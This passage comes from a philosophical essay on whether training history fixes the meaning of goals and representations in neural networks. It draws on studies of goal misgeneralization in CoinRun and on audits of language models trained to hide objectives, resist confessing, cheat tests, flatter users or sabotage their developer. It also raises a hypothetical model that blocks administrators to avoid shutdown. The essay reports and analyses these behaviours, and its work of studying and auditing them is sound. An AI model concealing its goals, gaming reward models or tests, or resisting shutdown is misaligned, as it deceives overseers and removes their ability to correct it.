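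Externalism creates a different kind of uncertainty. An externalist can hold that each of the two identical perceptrons has a definite meaning, and the inspector could find out which with one phone call. In the keycard case, however, we could know everything about the woman's brain, her past and her flat and still have several equally good answers. An internalist faces this problem too, because it doesn't depend on anything outside the system. The merged perceptron, with its two known but conflicting histories, may be a machine example of the same problem.

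Indeterminacy doesn't always prevent an inspector from detecting a lie. If the woman says she left the keycard in her car, her statement conflicts with every reasonable account of what she believes, so it is a lie on all of them. If she says it is on the bed, there may be no fact about whether she is saying what she believes. An inspector who doesn't know the history can similarly check whether the words and the belief conflict under every history that can't be ruled out. Learning more can rule out some of those histories, but the equally good interpretations may all remain however much the inspector learns.

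This could matter for the model that hid its user's gender. Its translations fit both the belief that *the user is female* and the belief that *feminine endings are appropriate here*. Its reply that it has no information about her gender contradicts the first belief more clearly than the second. Its private reasoning supports the first, because the model writes there that it knows the user is female, but Cooney and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect the model's internal computation.

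A safety case might rest on a claim such as "this model does not believe that it has goal $G$", which Cooney and colleagues would want to make with at least 95% confidence. If an inspector defines $G$ very narrowly, there may be no fact about whether the model believes it has exactly that goal. It would be better to define $G$ broadly enough that all reasonable interpretations agree, for example as *working against its developers* rather than as one particular way of doing so.

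## Reading goals and hidden objectives

To show that a model isn't working against its developers, an inspector has to find out what it is working towards. Finding the right content in its activations isn't enough. As Chalmers points out, a system might represent a war because it believes one has started or because it wants one to start. A thermostat has two states about temperature, one that represents the room as 60 degrees and one that sets a target of 70. The inspector therefore has to identify the states that the system acts to bring about. If her inputs don't activate a goal, it may be present only in the weights. Once she has found a goal, she still has to determine its content, which raises the disjunction problem again.

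### The frog and the coin

Even with a complete record of frog evolution, we couldn't tell whether the frog's detector is for food or for small, dark, moving things, because the flies that fed frogs were both. Desires have the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favor it. But selection may have favored the desire for sex because it led to babies, and people can want sex without wanting babies.

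In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a clear case of this in a neural network. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

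The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still handled the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. In a later rerun, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character can easily run into a coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the network's small advantage may come from having learned to avoid monsters and lava.

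The training records can't settle whether the network's goal was the coin or the right-hand end. Suppose the designers had given 10 points for reaching the spot beside the wall and had left the coin there as decoration. The rewards would have been the same, so the updates and the final weights would have been too. An externalist may answer that the goal was the coin, because the records show that the points were given for reaching it. But that would mean the network wanted coins all along, although it ran past them in level after level. Anyone who used the records to predict that it would stop for the coin would have been wrong.

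Moving the coin does separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues express the inference with Bayes' rule. A common assumption is that a system with reward function $R$ takes a route $\tau$ with probability $e^{R(\tau)}/Z_R$, where $Z_R$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{coin} \mid \tau)} = e^{R_{\text{right}}(\tau) - R_{\text{coin}}(\tau)} \times \frac{Z_{\text{coin}}}{Z_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{coin})}.$$

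In the training levels, every route earns the same under both reward functions. The first two factors are therefore 1, and even a million successful runs wouldn't change the inspector's odds. Suppose the coin is halfway along and the network runs past it to the end, which earns 10 under one function and 0 under the other. If both targets are equally easy to hit by luck, the odds in favor of "right" rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The exact figure depends on how reliably we assume systems pursue their goals, but this level is still far more informative than all the training levels together.

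An inspector needs only the weights and a copy of the game to run this test. CoinRun is therefore a poor example of training history revealing a goal that inspecting the weights would miss. Studying the network only on its training levels might well leave the goal unclear, and so would reading the training records.

The network also had two parts that learned from the same levels and ended up with different goals. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and didn't discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. This is good evidence that the actor's goal was *move right* rather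 than *reach the wall*, a distinction that is also missing from the training records.

In another of their experiments, the records do favor one goal, but the network seems to have acquired a different one. The network earned a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up the key it needed to open one. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

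When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the network became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the network to find them anywhere in a test level. Training history therefore affects which goal a network acquires. An inspector who knew that the coin never moved during training would be right to suspect a problem, but would still have to move the coin to find out what the network had learned.

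### Agents and the processes that create them

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. This well-known definition makes a system's history relevant to whether it pursues goals at all.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

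$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse with time to learn about the change will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

The definition also provides a way to tell what an agent values for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese turn up at random, regardless of where the mouse goes, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to changes in the ice. This shows that it valued its position only as a way of getting cheese.

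A network with frozen weights is more like the rock. The finished CoinRun network doesn't adapt if the coin moves, but training would have produced a different network if the coin had been elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat won't adjust, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

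If we accept this definition, weights alone can't show whether a simple network belongs to an agent. Two CoinRun networks could have identical weights even though one was trained and the other was drawn at random. Placing the coin elsewhere during training would have changed the trained network but not the random one, so only the trained network, together with its training process, counts as an agent.

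The definition also helps explain why "coin" seemed a reasonable answer. The training process was directed at coins, because it would have followed the coin to a new position, but the finished network heads right. An inspector is usually more interested in the finished network, because that is what people use.

The case for looking at history is weaker for language models, because we can tell them that something has changed. Kenton and colleagues note that people are such clear examples of agents partly because we can tell them about changes too. If a model reads in its prompt that a file has moved and then looks in the new place, it has adapted without any change to its weights. An inspector can test for this directly by describing many kinds of changes and checking whether the model's plans change sensibly.

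### Auditing models that hide an objective

Unlike the CoinRun network, a language model that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained in 2025 was supposed to hide its objective. The researchers asked four teams to find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, explain how the training worked and repeat it on a public model, Llama 3.3 70B.

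The training began with documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as preferring answers that recommend a film. In the original experiment, further training on example answers and reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. A final stage trained it to resist attempts to make it confess.

Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find it. Because the successful teams had both, the result can't show how much the weights and the data each contributed. Someone with the data could search it for strange documents, and the ones here describe the biases in plain English. The data also influenced the tools for reading activations, since the sparse autoencoder in the original audit was trained on the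 documents about reward models.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited many biases over the one that exploited few. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model became more likely to exploit those too. This result fits better with a general goal of pleasing reward models than with habits learned at this stage, which we wouldn't expect to extend to biases the model knew only from the documents. A version trained only on the high-scoring answers extended the behavior less well, so two ways of training much the same behavior can produce broader or narrower goals.

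Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for the objective in the activations, using a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents about reward models. One feature was active on those documents and when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged users to vote. But in ordinary conversations with the original model, it was active mainly on technical subjects, including chemistry, and on some passages about machine learning. An inspector who labeled it from those conversations might have called it a chemistry feature. The training documents suggested the more useful label. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a new auditing game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

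Testing one model can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These include flattering the user, inventing citations, and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

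With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used another model to write the openings of many texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results:

- On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
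- On models that learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%.
- On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

An inspector who doesn't know how a model learned its behavior therefore can't tell from these figures whether such a tool will help her.

The tools sometimes did much better than their averages. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. In other cases, the tool found good evidence but the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Its active features included some for the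 format of programming competitions, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about coding and puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better, so these figures may reflect the abilities of Claude Haiku 4.5 as much as the quality of the tools.

A hidden goal can also go unnoticed because nothing in the test gives the model a chance to pursue it. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that in a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that read activations helped the investigator find this. When another tool made the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because its training conversations had contained such users. The investigator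 then claimed to be from various AI companies and identified the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The method recovered part of the model's history from the weights, without any records.

Models that don't hide their goals are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag two harmless ones. None of the three saboteurs had learned to conceal what it was doing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their own models may also be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training leaves traces.

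### How precisely to describe a goal

A guess in AuditBench counts as correct if it matches a short description such as "cares strongly about animal welfare". It doesn't have to specify whether the model cares about insects, or whether it cares about animals in general or only the ones that users mention. Rajcic and Søgaard, whose classifiers failed to recover a network's task from its raw weights, raise this problem for all goals. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

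These three possibilities are quite easy to separate by experiment:

| What the mouse wants | It sees someone swap the cheese for another piece | Someone feeds it bread beforehand | It finds only bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| This piece of cheese | Loses interest | Still goes for the cheese | Ignores the bread |
| Any cheese | Goes for the new piece | Still goes for the cheese | Ignores the bread |
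| An end to hunger | Goes for the new piece | Stays where it is | Eats the bread |

However, each answer raises further questions. Does the mouse want the cheese now, or would tomorrow do as well? Does it want all of the cheese, or only the protein? Rajcic and Søgaard describe the general problem as distinguishing a goal with $n$ conditions, $\{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$, from a goal with one more, $\{p_1, \dots, p_{n+1}\}$. An experiment can separate them only if it produces a situation in which the first $n$ conditions hold and the extra one doesn't. In CoinRun, *get the coin* and *get the coin at the right-hand end* were indistinguishable until someone created such a situation.

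History-based theories have the same problem. Critics of Millikan note that eating a fly didn't benefit a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby. Her theory therefore seems to imply that the frog's state means *food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby*, with everything else that could have gone wrong ruled out too. Adding more detail to the evolutionary record would lengthen this list of conditions, when an inspector wants to shorten it.

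Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively seems too strong. Moving the coin gave an objective reason to reject the hypothesis that the CoinRun network was looking for coins. Each experiment rules out some descriptions of a goal, and the inspector can report what the remaining ones have in common, though she can't reasonably expect to be left with exactly one.

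She can also choose to test the distinctions that matter. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that blocks administrators from taking full control of its server. Its goal might be to keep out one particular administrator, keep out everybody, or avoid a shutdown. An inspector could send a different administrator, or have the same one guarantee that the model will keep running. The results would affect what the developers should do next. Whether the goal is to avoid a shutdown today or this week could matter too, but probably less.

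A system may also pursue a goal without having any internal state that represents it. In a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, brain activity in mice tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly. The CoinRun actor likewise needs only a tendency to move right, and might represent nothing about the end of the level. In that case, an inspector looking for a "goal feature" wouldn't find one, but could still predict where the network would go.

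Partly for this reason, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing AI systems in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals the systems have. They admit that these simulations may not resemble the situations in which people later use the systems. The same worry applies to any audit, since an inspector can only try situations that she thinks of or that her tools generate.

### Goals whose object can change

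A mouse that sees someone swap its cheese can react. But if someone secretly swaps the cheese for an exact replica, a mouse that wants that particular piece and a mouse that wants any cheese will behave identically, even though only the second gets what it wants.

Goals about people raise the same issue for language models. Human raters judge a chatbot's answers during training, so it might acquire a goal that we would describe as "approval from the raters". After training, those people may move on to other jobs, and the company may hire new ones or none at all. There are at least three ways to understand the goal, and they predict different behavior as long as the model finds out about the change:

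| What the model aims at | It learns that new raters with opposite tastes have taken over | It learns that the original raters, who no longer rate it, now have opposite tastes | It learns that nobody will rate this conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from the people who rated it in training | Keeps its style | Changes its style | Stops trying to please |
| Approval from whoever rates it now | Changes its style | Keeps its style | Stops trying to please |
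| Answers of the kind that earned approval | Keeps its style | Keeps its style | Keeps its style |

An inspector could run all of these tests by changing the prompt. The tests would be less reliable than the table suggests, because the model might not believe what it reads, or might guess that it is being tested. A model trained to hide its goal might also keep its usual style on purpose. But the inspector wouldn't need to know who the original raters were.

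If the model never finds out about the change, the first two readings predict the same behavior. If the company quietly replaces its raters and leaves the weights alone, the model answers every question as it would have before. It is now pleasing the wrong people on the first reading and the right ones on the second. No experiment on the model's present behavior can reveal this difference unless the experimenter tells the model about the change, which puts it in one of the situations in the table.

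The goal of the AuditBench model that favored Anthropic researchers is similarly ambiguous. It might be to please *people who work at Anthropic* or *people who say they do*. The two goals normally lead to the same answers because the model's only information about its users is what they write. The answers could differ if a user claimed to work at Anthropic and then accidentally revealed that this was a lie. A model with the first goal should then become less generous, while a model with the second might not change.

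Sometimes the inspector can identify a goal from the weights and still be unable to judge how dangerous it is. Suppose a model aims to obey *whoever controls the server it runs on*. While it runs on its developer's computers, this may look like ordinary obedience. If a criminal steals a copy, the copy has the same weights and the same goal in the narrow sense, but it will now obey the criminal. The inspector could catch Oscar in a lie without knowing which planet he was on. Here, she can predict from the weights that the copy will obey whoever controls its server, but she can't tell from them who that is.

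## Whether meaning fixed by history explains anything a model does

An inspector who can predict a model's behavior from its weights may never need to know facts outside them. Some philosophers argue that psychology should ignore any difference between exact duplicates, because duplicates behave alike. If they are right, content that depends on training history might exist, but it would explain nothing a model does, and safety researchers could ignore it.

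### The overnight swap

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on conversations in which people say what they think and ask whether they are right. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training rewards the answers they like. One feature activates when the answer that the chatbot is preparing agrees with the user, and later layers make such answers more likely. The users in these conversations are always right and always enjoy hearing it, so agreement always earns a reward and training strengthens the feature. On a theory like Millikan's, the feature represents *the user will approve*. (A follower of Neander might say that it represents only *this agrees with the user*.)

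A second company fine-tunes the same starting model on the same conversations, but rewards answers using a key written by experts. The first company's users are always right, so the key rewards exactly the answers they liked. The updates and the final weights are therefore the same. But in the second run, training kept the feature because it occurred with correct answers, so on the same theory it represents *this is correct*.

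On Monday night, someone replaces the first company's weights file with the second company's. By Tuesday morning the feature's content has changed, but nobody using the chatbot can tell. If it told a user on Monday that Sydney is the capital of Australia because he had said so first, it will do the same on Tuesday. The output is a function $y = g(W, x, s)$ of the weights, the input and the random numbers $s$ that the chatbot uses to choose among likely words, and it doesn't depend separately on the history of the weights.

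Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, used imaginary replicas of people to argue that a psychological theory should explain behavior only by properties that a person shares with any exact replica. This excludes any property that depends on the person's past. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He may know this, or he may merely believe it because he heard it from someone who was guessing. He would write the same answer either way, so his belief explains the answer and his knowledge adds nothing to the explanation.

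But beliefs have the same problem. Stich believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A replica made this morning would say so too, but it would be wrong, since it has never tasted wine. Stich assumes that a true belief and a false one can't be the same belief, so his principle implies that this belief doesn't explain why either Stich or the replica says so. In another of his examples, someone freezes him, ships him to Iceland and thaws him a century or two later. His belief that there are strawberry farms nearby is now false, although nothing inside him has changed.

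In a 1983 book, Stich developed this into the replacement argument. If a replica took your place, it would behave as you would have, so a science of behavior can ignore any differences between you and the replica. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), he says he had offered little support for this principle because he thought it was obvious and widely shared. The principle is even easier to accept for a chatbot, because anyone can check that two weights files are identical, whereas nobody can copy a person atom by atom.

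*Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan 1991) reconstructs and criticizes a different argument, which Jerry Fodor gave in 1987. Fodor calls every particle in the universe an "H-particle" while a certain dime of his lies heads up, and a "T-particle" while it lies tails up. Turning over the dime changes every particle from one kind to the other, but physicists have no reason to care, because it doesn't change what any particle can cause. Fodor holds that sciences classify things by their causal powers, and that these depend on a thing's internal make-up. On his view, swapping the two weights files, like turning over the dime, changes no causal powers.

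### What counts as the same behavior

Stich noticed a problem with the replacement argument. If a replica takes your place on the day you planned to sell your car, it can sign the papers and accept the check, but it can't sell the car, because it doesn't own it. His solution was to limit psychology to behavior described in a way that duplicates share, such as moving a pen across paper. (He gave up the argument altogether in 1996.)

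In a 1986 paper, Tyler Burge argued that psychology already describes people partly by their relations to their surroundings. Oscar asks for water and his duplicate asks for XYZ, although they make the same sounds. If these are different actions, duplicates don't always behave alike.

Egan uses two physically identical answering machines to show how far this reply can go. The one built for single people says "I love you. Please leave a message", and the one at the Isle of View Hotel says "Isle of View. Please leave a message". The sounds are the same, but a linguist would count two different messages. Fodor therefore can't infer from identical insides that two systems behave identically, unless he assumes what Burge denies. But Burge's supporters can't infer different internal states from different behavior either, because the difference between the two messages comes from where the machines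 are.

Burge's reply is even less help with the swapped chatbot, because its surroundings are the same on both days, with the same users asking the same things. We could say that it flattered people on Monday and made honest mistakes on Tuesday, but calling an answer flattery already assumes that the chatbot aims at approval. Egan rejects this kind of description as circular, since the difference in behavior is supposed to be evidence for the difference in content. Some descriptions do depend only on the past. If Tuesday's chatbot begins a reply with "As I told you yesterday", the claim is false, much as the replica's claim to own your car is. But the date of the swap explains the error without mentioning what the feature means.

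Other philosophers have attacked Fodor's claim that causal powers depend only on internal make-up. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) rejects the claim and also denies that content must be causally irrelevant just because a state could have had the same effects without it. In *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, Crawford (2003) also criticizes Fodor's argument, but agrees that the relations in Putnam's and Burge's examples make no difference to causal powers.

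Even if Lalor is right, someone still has to find something that the chatbot's history explains. Similarly, Egan sees nothing wrong in principle with classifying particles as H-particles by their relation to a dime, but she considers the classification useless because ordinary physics already explains everything the particles do. So a fair test for history-based content is whether omitting it would leave anything about the chatbot unexplained.

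### Why the feature promotes agreement

Fred Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* offers a possible answer by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with his thermostat, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the way someone connected the thermostat, which explains why it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. Dretske uses the example of a computer mouse in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

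When the user mentions Sydney, his message triggers the chatbot's agreement. The structuring cause is the training that linked the feature to agreement. In Dretske's version of teleosemantics, learning recruits a state *because* of what it indicates. Dretske requires the indication to be perfectly reliable during learning, and in our example it is, because the users always approve of agreement. On his theory, a state's content therefore helps explain why the state has its effects.

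The swap does change the explanation of why the feature promotes agreement. On Monday the explanation is that users clicked thumbs-up, and on Tuesday it is that agreement matched the experts' key. Neither Stich nor Fodor gives any reason to think these explanations are the same.

The difference could matter to a developer who wants the next chatbot to stop agreeing with people who are wrong. She might repeat the training and add conversations in which users make mistakes. Let $a$ be the feature's activation and $u$ the weight from the feature to agreement, so that the probability of agreeing is $p = 1/(1+e^{-ua})$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the reward as a label $y$, which is 1 if training favors agreement and 0 if it favors disagreement. As with the horse feature, the derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $(p-y)a$. With $u = 1$, $a = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, one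 of the added conversations has these effects:

| Source of the reward | What it favors when the user is wrong | $(p-y)a$ | New value of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' clicks | Agreement | −0.27 | 1.03 |
| Experts' answer key | Disagreement | +0.73 | 0.93 |

If users still enjoy hearing that they are right, the added conversations make the first company's problem worse but start to solve the second company's. The developer can't work out from the old chatbot's weights which result to expect, because both companies ended up with the same file. But she doesn't need to know if she has a reliable answer key, because using it together with the new conversations should work whatever happened last time. Knowing the history would mainly save her from paying for a repair that makes the problem worse.

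So history explains why the link exists, but it is less clear that *content* explains anything. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics complained that Dretske had answered the wrong question. He explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but they wanted to know how content makes a difference each time someone acts. Similarly, a developer investigating a bad answer wants to explain that particular answer, which the weights, the user's message and the random numbers determine. Dretske can fairly say that he was explaining something else, but then his explanation adds nothing to her account of why the model gave that answer.

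Ludwig also objects that if you became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain why he opened the window by saying that he wanted fresh air. You wouldn't need to know how he had learned to open windows. Ludwig adds that one belief can lead to many kinds of behavior, depending on what else a person believes and wants. Someone who thinks you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall. Learning can explain a link that it built, but not everything a state later does in new combinations with other states. If the company gives the chatbot access to users' calendars, for example, the feature might contribute to the chatbot hiding a double booking from someone who hates bad news, even though no reward in training ever strengthened that behavior.

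His most serious objection is that the past correlation between the feature and approval is enough to explain why the feature causes agreement. Training strengthened that link because the feature went with approval at the time. On Dretske's theory, "the feature represents approval" means that the feature came to cause some output because it indicated approval. If we then say that the feature causes agreement because it represents approval, we are saying that it causes agreement because it came to cause some output because it indicated approval, which explains the link by saying that it has an explanation.

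Ludwig considers the reply that content at least points towards the real cause, but he finds it puzzling that we wouldn't just mention the past correlation instead. With networks, mentioning content is practical because "This feature represents approval" is much shorter than a training log and helps a colleague guess where to look for trouble. But a convenient summary of the feature's past isn't an additional cause of what the feature does.

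### Explaining without doing the pushing

Perhaps content doesn't have to be a cause in that sense. Around 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit discussed a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules break the glass by hitting it. The temperature doesn't push on the glass, but it also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecules or other were almost bound to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation.

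An explanation of this kind can cover many networks at once. The first company might repeat its training from fifty random starting points and get fifty chatbots that use different directions for the feature and different weights to carry its influence, but nearly all agree with users who are wrong. The fact that training rewarded approval would explain this pattern much better than fifty lists of weights. Someone who had traced every step of one chatbot's calculation still wouldn't know whether to expect the same behavior from the others.

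This is a real advantage, but it belongs to the reward rather than to the feature's content. It would work as well to say that each chatbot now has a feature that activates on agreement and promotes it. That description covers the fifty chatbots and also the second company's chatbot, which was never rewarded for approval. The flask also differs because the water is at that temperature when the glass cracks, whereas last year's rewards can affect today's answers only through the changes they made to the weights.

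### Success, failure and malfunction

Nicholas Shea takes a different approach in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. He thinks content explains why behavior succeeds or fails, rather than why a body moves or a network produces certain words. The weights explain why the chatbot writes "Yes, it's Sydney", but not why it then gets a thumbs-up, because that also depends on the user. We can explain a thumbs-up by saying that the feature correctly represented that he would approve, and a thumbs-down by saying that it represented this incorrectly.

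This seems to me the most promising of the replies, since a complete account of the calculation inside a network never mentions success. But explaining success may require only present facts. The conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* gives two explanations of how Davidson finds his way around his house. One is that his brain contains an accurate model of the house, and the other is that the house shaped that model. Only the first applies to Swampman, who has no history with the house, but his model is just as accurate and he finds his way just as well. Similarly, the swapped chatbot pleased users on Monday and pleases them on Tuesday because its feature activates in cases where they approve.

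The paper nevertheless defends teleosemantics, arguing that history matters when an inner structure fits two things equally well. If part of Davidson's brain is as accurate about beeches as about elms, we can look at what shaped it and conclude that his mistakes are about elms, but nothing could settle this for Swampman. In the chatbot's training conversations, the feature fitted approval and correctness equally well, so which of them counts as success depends on its history. The table compares the two histories with the deployment function the chatbot would have if a company sold it for checking facts.

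| When the chatbot agrees | Kept because of approval | Kept because of correctness | Sold for checking facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is right and pleased | Success | Success | Success |
| The user is wrong and pleased | Success | Failure | Failure |
| The user is right but annoyed | Failure | Success | Success |

In the second row, training shaped a chatbot for approval, so by a history-based standard of malfunction it works perfectly when it confirms a false belief. Its developer would still want to fix it. This supports the claim in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* that researchers judge success by the tasks people now give a model, which may differ from what training selected for. The developer can use a history-based standard to check whether training produced what it rewarded, but not whether that result was worth having.

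History can also help identify a part that no longer does anything. *Breakwater* points out that hearts, eyes and memory systems still count as such when they have stopped working. Fodor is therefore wrong if he thinks that every science groups things by what they can currently cause. Suppose later fine-tuning reduces the approval feature's outgoing weights to zero. An engineer who has the earlier checkpoints can describe it as a disabled approval feature, and may worry that more training will reconnect it. Without the checkpoints, she could still discover that the feature activates on agreement and has no effect, which would be reason enough for the same worry.

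### History as evidence about untested inputs

If an inspector completely understood the weights, history would never improve her predictions. In symbols,

$$P(y \mid W, x, H) = P(y \mid W, x).$$

No inspector understands a large network this well. She can run the model on any input she thinks of, but she can't try them all, so she has to predict its other answers from a limited set of results $T$. For an untried input $x$, $P(y \mid T, x, H)$ can be very different from $P(y \mid T, x)$.

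Suppose her experience with other models suggests that 80% of chatbots trained on users' clicks agree with people whether or not they are right. Suppose the figure is 30% for chatbots trained with an answer key on conversations like these. Call such chatbots agreeable. An agreeable chatbot agrees with a mistaken user 95% of the time and any other chatbot does so 10% of the time, so each time she sees it happen, the odds that the chatbot is agreeable rise by a factor of 9.5. (All these figures are invented, and the calculation treats the tests as independent.)

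| Mistaken users the chatbot has agreed with | Chance it is agreeable, if trained on clicks | Chance it is agreeable, if trained on the key |
|---|---|---|
| None tested yet | 80% | 30% |
| 1 out of 1 | 97% | 80% |
| 3 out of 3 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The records strongly affect what she expects before she runs any tests, but hardly affect it after three. The two chatbots in the swap have the same weights, so either both are agreeable or neither is, and her starting figures differ only because of what she doesn't yet know about those weights. Her predictions about the two chatbots converge as she runs more tests, but on a history-based theory the feature's content remains different in each.

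Training records are most useful when an inspector is unlikely to think of the right test. Goel and colleagues' adapters couldn't recover any of the three-digit codes that triggered a hidden topic, but one line of the fine-tuning data would have revealed a code. Biderman and colleagues' case for studying how models change during training is also a reason for her to want checkpoints, whatever she thinks about meaning. Records can also mislead her, as they would have misled anyone who inferred from them that the CoinRun network was looking for coins.

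None of the replies to Stich and Fodor shows that history *fixes* content. Dretske and Shea start from theories on which it does, and argue that content fixed this way would explain something. Someone who rejects those theories can explain just as much by citing the same past rewards and the same present fit with the world.

The swap doesn't show that content is independent of history, either. Stich said only that Jones's knowledge that there is no greatest prime number adds nothing to an explanation of what Jones wrote. He didn't deny that Jones might *know* it. The content of the chatbot's feature could likewise be real but make no difference to the chatbot's answers.

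Stich accepted that duplicates can have different beliefs, and concluded that psychology might have to manage without beliefs. He suspected that the states duplicates do share represent nothing and are neither true nor false. Fodor hoped narrow content would fill the gap, but Stich thought it would be no more useful to psychology than ordinary content. If he is right, an inspector who ignores history can still report that the feature activates on agreement and promotes it, and can predict the next answer as well as someone who knows the history. But she may have no grounds for telling the first company whether its chatbot was flattering people or was simply mistaken.
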